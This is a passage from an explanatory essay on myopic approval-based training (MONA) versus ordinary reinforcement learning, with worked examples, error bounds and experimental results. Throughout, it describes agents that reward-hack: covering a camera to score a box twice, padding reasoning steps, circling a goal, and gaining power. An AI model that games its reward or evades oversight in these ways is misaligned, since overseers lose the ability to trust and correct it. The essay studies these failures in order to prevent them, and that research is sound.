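The ratings varied a lot within each group, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. But participants clearly judged the same step more favourably after bad behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy. The negative rating for the "alright" dog does not quite fit, because repeating its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero. Perhaps those participants had expected the dog to improve.

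If ratings depend on the agent's current policy, a developer can't collect them once and treat them as a fixed approval function. Praise for a mediocre step is useful while the agent is doing something worse, but it can hold the agent back later. Trainers may also stop praising a good action once the agent has mastered it. MacGlashan and colleagues found in a robot test that an algorithm designed for constant ratings can then unlearn the behaviour. They prove that a policy gradient method, which can use changing feedback directly, converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage under the current policy. As the policy iteration example showed, such feedback can still lead to the two-step hack if it tracks the measured reward.

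Developers of language models usually ask people to compare two pieces of behaviour instead of rating one. The standard assumption has been that people prefer the behaviour that collects more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) instead argues for a model based on *regret*, the amount by which each decision falls short of the best available one. In the paper's example, two short paths in a game each collect a reward of −2, at −1 per step. One follows the best route to the goal, while the other makes the rest of the journey longer and has a total regret of 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first. In data from human participants that Knox and others published in 2022, regret predicted preferences better than collected reward did.

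Regret is the negative of the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s,a) − V*(s). If people's preferences follow regret, the function that developers learn from them and call a reward is an estimate of optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues recommend that the agent choose the action with the highest estimate at each step, which amounts to myopic optimization of non-myopic approval. They also show, in line with Jia and colleagues' more general result, that using the exact advantages as rewards does no harm, but using estimates with errors can. If the estimates around a loop add up to more than 0, the agent may circle forever, as with Knox and Stone's positive circuits.

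The regret model also makes sense of a common practice in training chatbots. Developers learn a reward function for conversations with several turns, but then train each response separately, as if the discount factor were 0. This is hard to justify if the function measures reward, because a response can affect the rest of the conversation. If it measures advantage, the score already includes those later effects.

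The regret model assumes that each person has their own hidden reward function, so it leaves open whose goals the advantages refer to. For someone who shares the designer's goals, the optimal advantages at S in the camera example are −0.51 for Push, 0 for Detour and −0.52 for Block. For someone who cares only about the measured reward, they are −0.98, −0.47 and 0. Both people judge actions by their long-term merit, but only the second would prefer to cover the camera.

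More recent work suggests that a developer can influence which quantity people's judgements reflect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the rules and scoring of a delivery game and asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. Some participants saw the reward that each route had collected and others saw its regret. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices shifted towards whichever number they saw. In a second experiment, training people to calculate one of the two quantities had a similar effect. Changing only the wording of the question also shifted choices, though less consistently.

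Training in regret did not carry over when participants moved to a new game with different scoring, while training in collected reward did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired, because regret is harder to work out and they also had to learn a second game. Those trained in regret did report more difficulty concentrating. If that explanation is right, non-myopic approval has a practical problem, since working out regret, unlike collected reward, requires people to think about the future.

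Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also review studies of people who label data for language models. Some labellers change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and override their own judgement to teach it norms they think it should have. Labellers also differ in how they interpret the principles developers give them. Their ratings may then accurately reflect what they want the system to become, which can differ from both the measured reward and the designer's intention.

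## Turning an approval function back into a reward function

Up to now the reward has come first, and the overseer has tried to predict it or improve on it. Ngo's 2020 essay also goes in the opposite direction. It starts from an approval function, which can be any rule that gives a number to every action in every state, and constructs a reward function for which ordinary reinforcement learning favours the same behaviour:

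R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and it counts as 0 if the episode has ended. An action's reward is its score minus the discounted score of the best action at the next step. This is the Bellman optimality equation with M in place of Q*, solved for the reward.

### Why the formula works

To check the formula, we can add up R over an episode, with γ = 1 for simplicity. Each step's reward subtracts the best score available at the next step. The reward at that next step then adds the score of whichever action the agent takes there. If the agent takes the best-approved action, the two cancel. If it takes another action, a *shortfall* remains, which is how far that action's score is below the best score in the same state. The total is therefore

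M(s₀,a₀) − (the sum of the shortfalls at all later steps)

Because shortfalls are never negative, the most total reward an agent can get after starting with a₀ is M(s₀,a₀), which it gets by taking the best-approved action at every later step. The optimal action value is defined as the most total reward an agent can get after starting with a given action, so M is Q* for the reward R. An agent trained on R over the whole episode should therefore choose the same actions as a myopic agent trained on M. With discounting, later shortfalls count for less, and when outcomes are random, the result holds on average.

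Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses nearly the same formula to prove that when two actions are tied, a tiny change in the reward function can abruptly change the best behaviour. Xu chooses the action values first and works back to the reward, because it is hard to say directly how changing the reward will affect the action values. *From r to Q∗* (2024) has a version for language models that write one token at a time. It proves that every reward function in this setting has its own optimal action-value function, and that every such function comes from one reward.

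The argument can fail if an episode never ends, because the best score in the latest state is always still subtracted from the total reward. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or finish, which ends the episode. The overseer gives waiting a score of 1 and finishing 0.5, so a myopic agent waits forever. Ngo's formula gives waiting a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 and finishing a reward of 0.5, so an agent trained on the total reward would eventually finish. A time limit restores the equivalence, because waiting on the last step then earns the full 1. A discount factor of 0.99 also restores it, because each wait then earns 0.01 and the discounted total for waiting forever is 1.

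More generally, if the rewards are bounded, a discount factor below 1 guarantees that the Bellman equation has only one solution. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the equation as an update, much like a pass of value iteration. This update always brings two different sets of values closer together, so it can't leave both unchanged, as it would if both were solutions.

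The conversion also requires finding the highest approval score available at the next step. Ngo acknowledges that this is not straightforward when actions vary continuously, but expects that anyone who can judge long-term value well could come up with a nearly equivalent reward. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 options if an action is a single token, but about 10⁴⁷⁰ if an action is a 100-token reply. An overseer who spends hours on each score could never compare them all. A learned model of her scores could estimate the maximum, but any errors in the estimate would end up in the reward. Myopic training avoids this problem because it only needs scores for actions that the agent tries.

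### The converted rewards in the camera example

Ngo's essay has no worked example of this kind. The figures below come from applying his formula to the simplified camera task and its three invented overseers. The stand-in's scores at K include the immediate measured reward, so she gives "Score twice" a score of 1.98.

| State | Action | Measured reward | R from the reward forecaster | R from the stand-in | R from the intended-value forecaster |
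|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Push | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| S | Detour | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| S | Block | −0.01 | 1.97 − 1.98 = −0.01 | 0.98 − 1.98 = −1.00 | 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01 |
| K | Finish once | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| K | Score twice | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | −1.00 |

Converting the reward forecaster's approval into a reward function gives the measured reward again, along with the incentive to hack it. Converting the intended-value forecaster's approval gives the corrected reward that Ngo would want a well-informed designer to write, which includes the penalty for scoring twice.

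The stand-in's approval converts to a stranger reward function, which now penalizes covering the camera by 1.00 even though that move does no harm by itself. Scoring twice still gives 1.98, so an agent that does both gets 0.98, slightly less than the 0.99 for pushing one box. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward would therefore avoid the hack because of the penalty on the hack's first move.

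The *Bellman residual* explains where the changes come from. It is the gap between an action's score and its measured reward plus the best score at the next step:

δ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max M(s′,a′)] − M(s,a)

Ngo's reward is, on average, the measured reward minus this residual, R = r − δ. For the reward forecaster, the residual is 0 everywhere because her scores satisfy the Bellman equation. For the stand-in, the residual for Block is −0.01 + 1.98 − 0.98 = 0.99. Her score for Block assumes that she will finish once, but after the agent has covered the camera, she gives Score twice a higher score. For the intended-value forecaster, the residual is 0 for Block and 2.98 for Score twice, where she disagrees with the measured reward.

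A residual is not necessarily a sign of safety. The stand-in's residual for Detour is 1.30, and there it takes away the reward for a good action that she doesn't understand. If an overseer exactly predicts what would happen if an expert with policy μ took over, the residual is

δ(s,a) = γ E[max Q^μ(s′,a′) − V^μ(s′)]

This is the most an agent could gain at the next step by departing once from the expert's behaviour. The equivalent reward therefore penalizes an agent for entering any state where it could outdo the expert, whether by cheating or through legitimate skill.

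We could also convert the stand-in's scores by subtracting the score of the action she would take next instead of the best score. For Block this gives 0.98 − 0.99 = −0.01, the original reward. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) proves that for any fixed continuation policy, this second conversion matches each reward function with exactly one action-value function. The same scores therefore correspond to two rewards, depending on the conversion. The measured reward explains why the stand-in gives those scores, given how she would finish the task. Ngo's reward would lead a far-sighted agent to follow them.

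This limits what the converse shows about the value of an overseer. To calculate the fine on Block, a designer would need the stand-in's score of 0.98 for that action and the best score at K. A search could find the 1.98 without anyone realizing that scoring twice is a hack, but the 0.98 comes from her judgement of how she would finish the task. So a reward with the same effect exists, but a designer who hasn't foreseen the hack would probably have no reason to write it before collecting her approval.

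### How shaping removes the future from the reward

Developers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster. The danger is that the agent will pursue these extra rewards at the expense of the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. It starts from a *potential* Φ(s), any number assigned to each state, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

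F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*TACO* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, proves that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the best policies unchanged. Over an episode, the extra terms cancel until only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot affect the potential of the state it starts in. The optimal value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions does not change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that terminal states must have a potential of 0 when episodes are finite. Otherwise an agent might choose an ending because of its potential.

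Now let the potential be the overseer's best score in each state, Φ(s) = max M(s,b), where b ranges over the actions available in s. Adding the shaping term to Ngo's reward gives

M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′) + γ max M(s′,a′) − max M(s,b) = M(s,a) − max M(s,b)

The terms for the next state cancel, leaving a reward equal to the negative of the shortfall, which is how far an action's score falls below that of the best-approved action. With the stand-in's scores, Push earns 0, Block −0.01 and Detour −0.79. At K, Score twice earns 0 and Finish once earns −0.99. The penalty for covering the camera has shrunk from 1.00 to 0.01, but the best behaviour is still to push the box. The size of a penalty in one version of an equivalent reward is therefore weak evidence of how bad the overseer thinks the action is.

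If M is exactly Q*, this shaped reward is the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal whenever the highest reward in every state is 0. The agent can then never get a reward above 0 later, so it has no reason to accept a loss now. They point out that the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and that planning further ahead wastes computation. The theorem also applies to the shaped version of any approval function, so ordinary and myopic training favour the same actions.

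Farquhar and colleagues call non-myopic approval "a kind of reward shaping". At horizon 1, this fits Ng, Harada and Russell's form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), well. Approval that estimates the value of the next state supplies γΦ(s′) but leaves out −Φ(s). This does not change a myopic agent's choice, because Φ(s) is the same for every available action. Over longer horizons the omission matters, because nothing cancels the approval from earlier steps. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that adding an action value to the reward at each step is not potential-based shaping.

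### Whether the construction proves too much

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that Ngo's formula applies to any rule for scoring actions, even a meaningless one. Suppose each action in each state gets a fixed random number between 0 and 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest number. The formula gives a reward function that makes this behaviour optimal. Turner has argued elsewhere that the best policies for most reward functions seek power, but it would be absurd to conclude that this agent probably seeks power just because some reward function fits its behaviour. Turner concludes that an argument about the dangers of approval has to use specific facts about how the overseer decides what to approve.

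This is a good objection to using the formula alone to argue about safety. Every approval function has an equivalent reward, whether the behaviour it teaches is safe or dangerous, so the existence of that reward doesn't show which it is. But Ngo's case has a further premise. He thinks that an overseer who wants a highly capable agent will have to approve of actions because they lead to valuable states, and gaining power often helps with that. This claim about how the overseer arrives at her scores may be right or wrong, but the formula doesn't support it.

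Turner also pointed out that the construction fails for some approval functions if rewards may depend only on states or outcomes. Suppose an agent can get into a building by asking a guard or by forging a pass, and everything afterwards is the same either way. An overseer might score asking 1 and forging 0. A reward that depends only on the resulting state would be the same for both actions. Ngo's formula can distinguish them because it allows a reward for the action itself.

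Ordinary reinforcement learning also allows such rewards, so this does not refute Ngo's claim as he states it. A designer could also get around the restriction by adding a record of the agent's past actions to the description of the state. But people who worry about agents trained on outcomes are often thinking of goals about the state of the world, such as earning as much money as possible. Approval can instead express rules of conduct, such as not forging passes. Calling both "reward" hides a difference that may affect what the agent later does.

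### Whether converting approval throws away useful work

Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that perfect approval can be turned into perfect reward, at least if there are few actions to compare, but he questioned why anybody would want to do it. An overseer who scores actions by their long-term merit has already solved the credit assignment problem. Ngo's formula removes this information from each score, so the agent has to work it out again from the rewards.

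In the camera example, the stand-in gives the agent the value of Block directly, as 0.98. After conversion, the agent gets −1.00 for Block and has to learn that K is worth 1.98 before it can recover the same number. This can take much more work in a longer task, because value iteration, for instance, carries information about a reward back only one step per pass. Shah suggested training the agent on the approval scores by supervised learning, which he expected to be more efficient. The scores are fixed targets, whereas an agent that learns action values from rewards has to keep revising its own estimates.

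Ngo concedes that myopic training would do better than training on a mechanically converted reward. He is more interested in overseers who use what happens later to correct their earlier judgements. For example, they could judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts than from the draft alone. But the rewards would then contain information that the original approval did not. Any advantage would come from that information, so it would not show that converting the approval was worthwhile.

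Shaping with the best scores avoids Shah's problem, but by putting the approval back into the reward. The resulting reward differs from the original scores only by a constant in each state, and myopic training is the easiest way to learn from it.

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a method for training language-model agents that also uses judgments of individual steps directly. A general-purpose model scores the steps, and the training algorithm adds these scores to the advantages, which determine how much to reinforce each step. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn the judge's assessment indirectly from a reward. The method is not MONA, because the other part of the advantage still comes from outcomes.

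### The error of adding up approvals as if they were rewards

Ngo's formula subtracts the best score at the next step to prevent the repeated counting that made Block look better than Detour when an agent added up its Q* scores. This problem gets worse the longer a reward takes to arrive. If γ = 1 and every score correctly predicts the total reward still to come, a reward that arrives at step 50 is included in all 50 scores, so their sum counts it 50 times. The same reward at step 2 is counted only twice. An agent that maximizes the sum therefore has an incentive to delay success for as long as possible while keeping it within reach.

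This mistake is easy to make when training language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the reward for a step in a solution as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer, which is a value. It then adds up these rewards, with an optional discount, to score the solution. Without discounting, a five-step solution with a 90% chance of success at every step scores 4.5. Padding the solution to twenty steps without changing its chance of success raises the score to 18.

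Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can turn out. They study an agent that optimizes a mixture of the true reward and the long-term value of each state. In their example, the agent starts in a common state that has a reward of 0 and usually takes a long time to leave. It can then pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. The aim is to maximize average reward per step.

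Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and each stay in the common state lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps returning to the goal gets an average true reward of (−1 + 100)/102, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the training reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. Repeatedly returning to the goal then earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays there forever and gets an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small share of value in the mixture leads to this result if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave.

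The same training reward would work in this example if the agent looked only one step ahead and compared the states it could move to. From the intermediate state it would go on to the goal, because 100 is more than 5. The mistake is adding up numbers that are meant only for comparing possible next moves.

Marklund and colleagues also explain how a developer could make this mistake unintentionally. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a person who prefers recordings in which a robot gets closer to some treasure. A method that makes the standard assumption that people choose whichever behaviour collects more reward will learn that getting closer is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single moves and take the value of the next state into account, this method can learn the value function and treat it as a reward.

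Their evidence from real training is more limited. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was high for a position that leads to success. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

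*Stop Summation* (2025) reports a related problem in training language models to reason. When the training algorithm added up scores for individual steps, a model learned to write more "thinking" steps, which scored well, and fewer steps that attempted a solution and might be wrong. The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead of the sum. But the scoring model already scored thinking steps too highly, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from counting the future repeatedly.

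When Farquhar and colleagues lengthen the optimization horizon in Camera Dropbox, they avoid counting approval repeatedly by summing the measured rewards and adding approval only once, at the end. In their test-writing task, ordinary reinforcement learning does add the score for the tests, which they regard as a form of approval, to the reward for the code. But adding the two can't fully explain the hack, which also depends on crediting the choice of tests with the reward for the code.

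A developer who wants to use estimates of value over a long horizon can instead reward changes in value, as in potential-based shaping. *PGPO* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents. It estimates how promising a state is from the results of several attempts that passed through it, then credits each action with the change in that estimate from one state to the next. Decreases in value have to count as well as increases. In a 1998 example that Marklund and colleagues mention, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to circle the goal without reaching it. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the cyclist would have lost as much for moving away as it gained for coming back.

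## How errors in approval compare with errors in reward

No real overseer forecasts exactly, so the equivalence matters in practice only if it holds despite small errors. It does, because nearly exact scores lead to behaviour that is nearly the best by whatever standard the overseer is forecasting, which means reward hacking if that standard is a hackable reward.

### How much a small error can cost

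Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose every score is within ε of the optimal action value Q*(s,a), and the agent always takes the highest-scored action. Compared with the best policy, it loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) give a short proof that L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ), where L is the largest loss from any state. The overseer may score the best action ε too low and a worse one ε too high, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε. Everything afterwards adds at most γL. So L ≤ 2ε + γL, which rearranges to the bound.

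If the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, the bound gives these figures:

| γ | Largest possible total | Maximum loss if scores are within 0.01 | Maximum loss if scores are within 1% of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

In the last column, the figures for 0.99 and 0.999 exceed the largest possible total, so they guarantee nothing. Singh and Yee therefore warn that γ must not be too close to 1.

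The formula gives no limit when γ = 1, but Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for tasks of fixed length without discounting. The same reasoning about single choices gives a maximum loss of 2ε per step, or 100ε over the 50 steps of Camera Dropbox. Errors of 0.01 could therefore reduce the total reward by up to 1, the reward for one box.

Errors in the reward have the same worst case as errors in approval, so approval has no advantage by that measure. Suppose ordinary training perfectly optimizes a reward that is wrong by at most ε on each step. The total for any policy is then wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). Training may underrate the best policy by that amount and overrate another by as much, so it also loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But an action value adds up many rewards, so it is usually much harder to estimate to within ε than a single reward is.

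MONA's approval contains an immediate reward and a forecast, and both can be wrong. Singh and Yee also bound the loss in this case, by (2α + 2γε)/(1 − γ), where α is the largest error in the reward and ε is the largest error in the value of the next state. If both errors are 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 3.98.

An overseer can't measure ε directly without knowing Q*, but she can bound it using the Bellman residual. If no residual is larger than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). This check only tests how well she forecasts the measured reward, so an overseer who forecasts intended value would appear to be wrong even where she justifiably disagrees with that reward.

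### What near-accuracy means for a hackable reward

In the camera example, the reward forecaster gives Block 1.97 and the next-highest action, Detour, 1.50. Their order can change only if her errors reach half the difference, or 0.235. At K, Score twice leads by 0.99, so errors would have to reach 0.495. An overseer whose forecasts are wrong by as much as 0.2 everywhere therefore still teaches the whole hack, and making her more accurate would not prevent it.

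The same tolerance for error applies to the intended-value forecaster. On her scale, Detour scores 0.51 higher than Push, so the agent still takes the detour if her error on each action is below 0.255.

When a hack and an honest strategy earn almost the same measured reward, small errors can determine which one is learned. Suppose an honest route had a measured reward and an intended value of 1.96. Training with a reward forecaster whose errors were just over 0.005 might produce either this route or the hack. Their measured rewards would differ by only 0.01, but the intended value would be 1.96 for the honest route and −1.01 for the hack. The bound limits only the difference in measured reward.

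Singh and Yee warn of a related problem in tasks where only reaching the goal matters. With γ = 0.8, a goal worth 1 that is 20 steps away is worth only about 0.01 now, so an agent could never reach it and still have a very small loss.

### How small a chance of hacking is enough

A reward forecaster who gives the double score a probability of p scores Block at 0.98 + 0.99p, as before, and Push at 0.99. She therefore prefers Block once p exceeds 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. She could be almost 99% sure that the agent will finish only once and still approve of covering the camera.

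The 1% threshold depends heavily on the numbers in the example. In general, the threshold is the penalty for setting up the hack divided by the extra reward if the hack works. The penalty for covering the camera is only 0.01 here because the example treats it as a single move. If it took ten extra moves, and the second box took another ten, the threshold would be 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If each of those moves also had a penalty of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the threshold would be 100%, and the hack would not be worth attempting. A better honest alternative also raises the threshold, which is why Block needs a probability of about 53% to beat Detour.

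A larger reward lowers the probability needed for Block to beat Push. If the second box gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, a probability of 0.01% would be enough. Hacks that take little preparation and yield very large rewards therefore require the least foresight from a reward forecaster. She only has to give the hack a small chance and count its reward as good.

### Whether mistakes in approval do less harm

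Rohin Shah's main argument for myopic training, in a 2020 exchange with Ngo, was that small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. A simple reward, such as points for collecting berries, can make it worthwhile for an agent to gain power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. An agent trained on approval has this incentive only if the overseer thinks gaining power is the right thing to do.

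Shah's example was a program that learned to drive a boat in circles instead of finishing a race. He thought a person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling. He conceded that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have prevented it too, but thought people were better at judging actions than at assigning rewards.

Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would work only if the overseer approved of many separate actions. The overseer's mistakes would all have to support the same plan, which Turner thought possible but was not convinced would happen.

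Ngo replied that the judgements are not really separate. An overseer who wants berries will approve of whatever she expects to produce berries, including gaining power. If she overrates some later state, she will overrate every action that leads there. Ngo therefore thought it made little sense to measure an error by the number of states it affects. The error that matters is in the process that generates the approval, and a small error there can change many scores.

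Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, distinguished independent errors from shared ones, which helps to separate these two positions. He considered an idealized overseer called HCH, a person who can pass questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. If HCH is trustworthy, random and independent errors in its answers to different questions would be acceptable. But if many copies relied on one copy's false conclusion about human values, the result could be as bad as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

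Shah claimed that with myopic training, small errors in what the training optimizes are unlikely to cause huge errors in outcomes. Demski suggested that a useful definition of myopic training should make this claim true, but he didn't know how to write one. Requiring training to look only one step ahead is not enough, because an agent trained that way could still learn to imitate a far-sighted agent and inherit its mistakes.

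The camera example shows both kinds of error. Start with the intended-value forecaster, who correctly gives Score twice −1.00, and suppose that 1.98 appears somewhere in its place:

| Mistake | Training | Value of Block at S | What the agent does from S | Intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Myopic | 0.98 | Detour | 1.50 |
| The overseer mis-scores Score twice, but only when the agent is at K | Myopic | 0.98 | Detour | 1.50 |
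| The overseer believes a second box is good and uses this belief in every forecast | Myopic | 1.97 | Block, then Score twice | −1.01 |
| The reward for Score twice is wrong | Ordinary | 1.97 | Block, then Score twice | −1.01 |

The mistake is 2.98 in every case. If it affects only the score at K, it does no harm to an agent that starts at S, because no other score leads the agent to K. Ordinary training passes the mistaken reward back to Block, so the agent learns to seek out the state where the reward is wrong. This difference supports Shah. But there is also support for Ngo, because a false belief about the second box has the same effect under myopic training. The overseer uses that belief when she forecasts what Block will lead to, and scores Block accordingly.

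An isolated mistake can still do harm if it affects a state the agent visits. If the overseer accidentally gave Block a score of 1.60, the agent would cover the camera and earn 0.98 instead of 1.50. The bad score would not lead to a second bad action, because her scores at K are correct and the agent would then finish once.

The difference grows with the length of the hack. Suppose a hack takes ten steps and the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly preferring each one. If her mistakes are independent, she will approve all ten about once in ten billion cases. But if they all come from one false belief about the final state, she will approve all ten whenever she holds that belief.

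Whether Shah's claim holds therefore depends on why overseers make mistakes. Slips and fatigue might cause fairly independent errors, while misunderstanding the task would distort many scores at once. Asking the stand-in how she would finish the task herself does not prevent such a misunderstanding. If she thought a second box was welcome, she would plan to push it in and would give Block a score of 1.97.

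### Noise and horizon in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval contains random errors. Most of their experiments used a four-by-four grid, with the hole in the bottom left corner and the camera looking along the bottom row from the right. They placed the agent at random and kept both boxes off the edges of the grid, in positions from which the agent could push them into the hole.

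To imitate better and worse overseers, they added normally distributed noise with mean 0 to the exact approval and varied its standard deviation. They also varied the optimization horizon h from 1 to the full episode length.

With exact approval, the fully myopic agent did what the designers intended. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, agents increasingly blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. They did so for the same reason as in the simplified example, where the hack takes two steps. An agent with h = 2 itself adds the 1.98 at K to Block's −0.01, so the overseer's opinion of Block no longer matters.

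With noisier approval, agents with a very short horizon often failed differently, by not getting any box into the hole. Longer horizons helped, and even with a lot of noise there was some horizon at which agents did well without hacking.

A myopic agent needs such precise approval here because a move in the right direction is usually worth only about 0.02 more than a move in the wrong one. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so a state one step closer to success is worth 0.01 more, and a state one step further away is worth 0.01 less. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the better move gets the higher score only about 56% of the time. An agent that looks further ahead can count the reward of 1 for the box itself, which is much larger than the noise.

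The results support a limited version of Shah's claim. Random errors mostly made myopic agents less capable and did not give them a reason to hack. But these errors are close to the kind Demski considered acceptable. The experiment did not include an overseer with a false belief about the second box. Such a belief would have raised the scores of many states on the way to the hack at once.

Very large random errors also caused harm. Farquhar and colleagues compared agents given approval with a noise level of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box, with agents given no approval. The agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they were better at avoiding the hack. Presumably, the noise gave high scores by chance to some states on the way to the hack.

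### Choosing a horizon between the two extremes

An intermediate horizon would be attractive if it could be long enough for the task but too short for any hack. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a version of the task with four semi-transparent boxes. The agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, depending on the experiment. The more it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. When they enlarged the original grid instead, both the intended behaviour and the hack took more steps, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

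Outside a test environment, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it conservatively. Larger steps carry the same risk as a longer horizon, because an agent can do more before the overseer scores it.

A horizon above 1 also creates indirect incentives, because rewards beyond the horizon can still influence earlier behaviour. Suppose training credits each action with the rewards from its own step and the next. The reward at step 3 doesn't count towards the action at step 1, but it affects what the agent learns to do at step 2, and the reward at step 2 counts towards the action at step 1. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than optimizing the whole episode, but consider the effects hard to predict.

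A longer horizon does not always bring a higher reward, either. They describe a three-step task in which the agent chooses an upper or a lower path at the start and has no meaningful choices afterwards. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns −91. The following rewards, for example, would produce this result:

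| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total after one step | Total after two steps | Total after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

Looking three steps ahead makes the upper path best again. Only optimization over the full episode is certain to do at least as well as optimization over any shorter horizon. The myopic agent was lucky that the better first step also led to the better final step. The example has no approval function. With accurate approval, the agent wouldn't need luck, because approval of the first step would reflect that the upper path leads to 100.

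### Results with a neural network

The noise experiments used value iteration. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in the same environment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. They used exact approval for MONA, ran ten trials of each kind of training and later released the data. Heath reports the final figures from that release:

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended | Failed |
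|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication of the neural-network result. Heath did rerun the value-iteration experiment from the published code.

An agent might not learn a hack under MONA either because approval steers it away so early that it never discovers the hack, or because training does not reward the hack even when the agent tries it. To distinguish these explanations, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. They ran this test three times and showed the run with the highest measured reward, but all three gave similar results.

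This is good evidence that MONA's incentives matter here, not just its effect on exploration. The two language-model tasks also used imperfect approval, but only Camera Dropbox allowed a systematic comparison of error levels. Even there, the neural networks received exact approval.

### Learned approval

In practice, the overseer would often be a trained model, and its mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges some feature of a situation, it will tend to misjudge every situation with that feature. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, took a step towards testing this by building several replacements for the exact approval in Camera Dropbox. They included noisy and deliberately misspecified versions, and approval from classifiers with and without calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

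The classifiers were simple statistical models that used only the time, state and action. Heath trained them on 512 or 2,048 examples and tried agents with horizons of 1 and 4. None of the agents with learned approval hacked nearly as often as agents given ordinary training. The best run used calibrated classifiers, 512 examples and a horizon of 1. It had no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

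The lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent did neither in the remaining 88.1% of episodes, and its average return by the designers' standard was −0.363. An agent that wanders until time runs out gets −0.50, so this one had learned very little. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the classifiers' signal may have been too weak to teach coherent behaviour.

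The runs were also very short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps, and most configurations had only one run. Ordinary reinforcement learning might not have discovered the two-box hack in so few steps either. Heath thinks that with longer training, the agents might learn either the intended task or how to exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

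## What can still differ when the two training signals are equal

An overseer who forecasts the measured reward exactly gives each action the same credit as outcome-based training, but gives it before the outcome happens. As long as the forecast is right, the timing doesn't affect which actions training favours. It does affect what the agent could gain by interfering with its feedback, and some researchers have hoped it also affects how the agent thinks.

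### Reading incentives from a diagram

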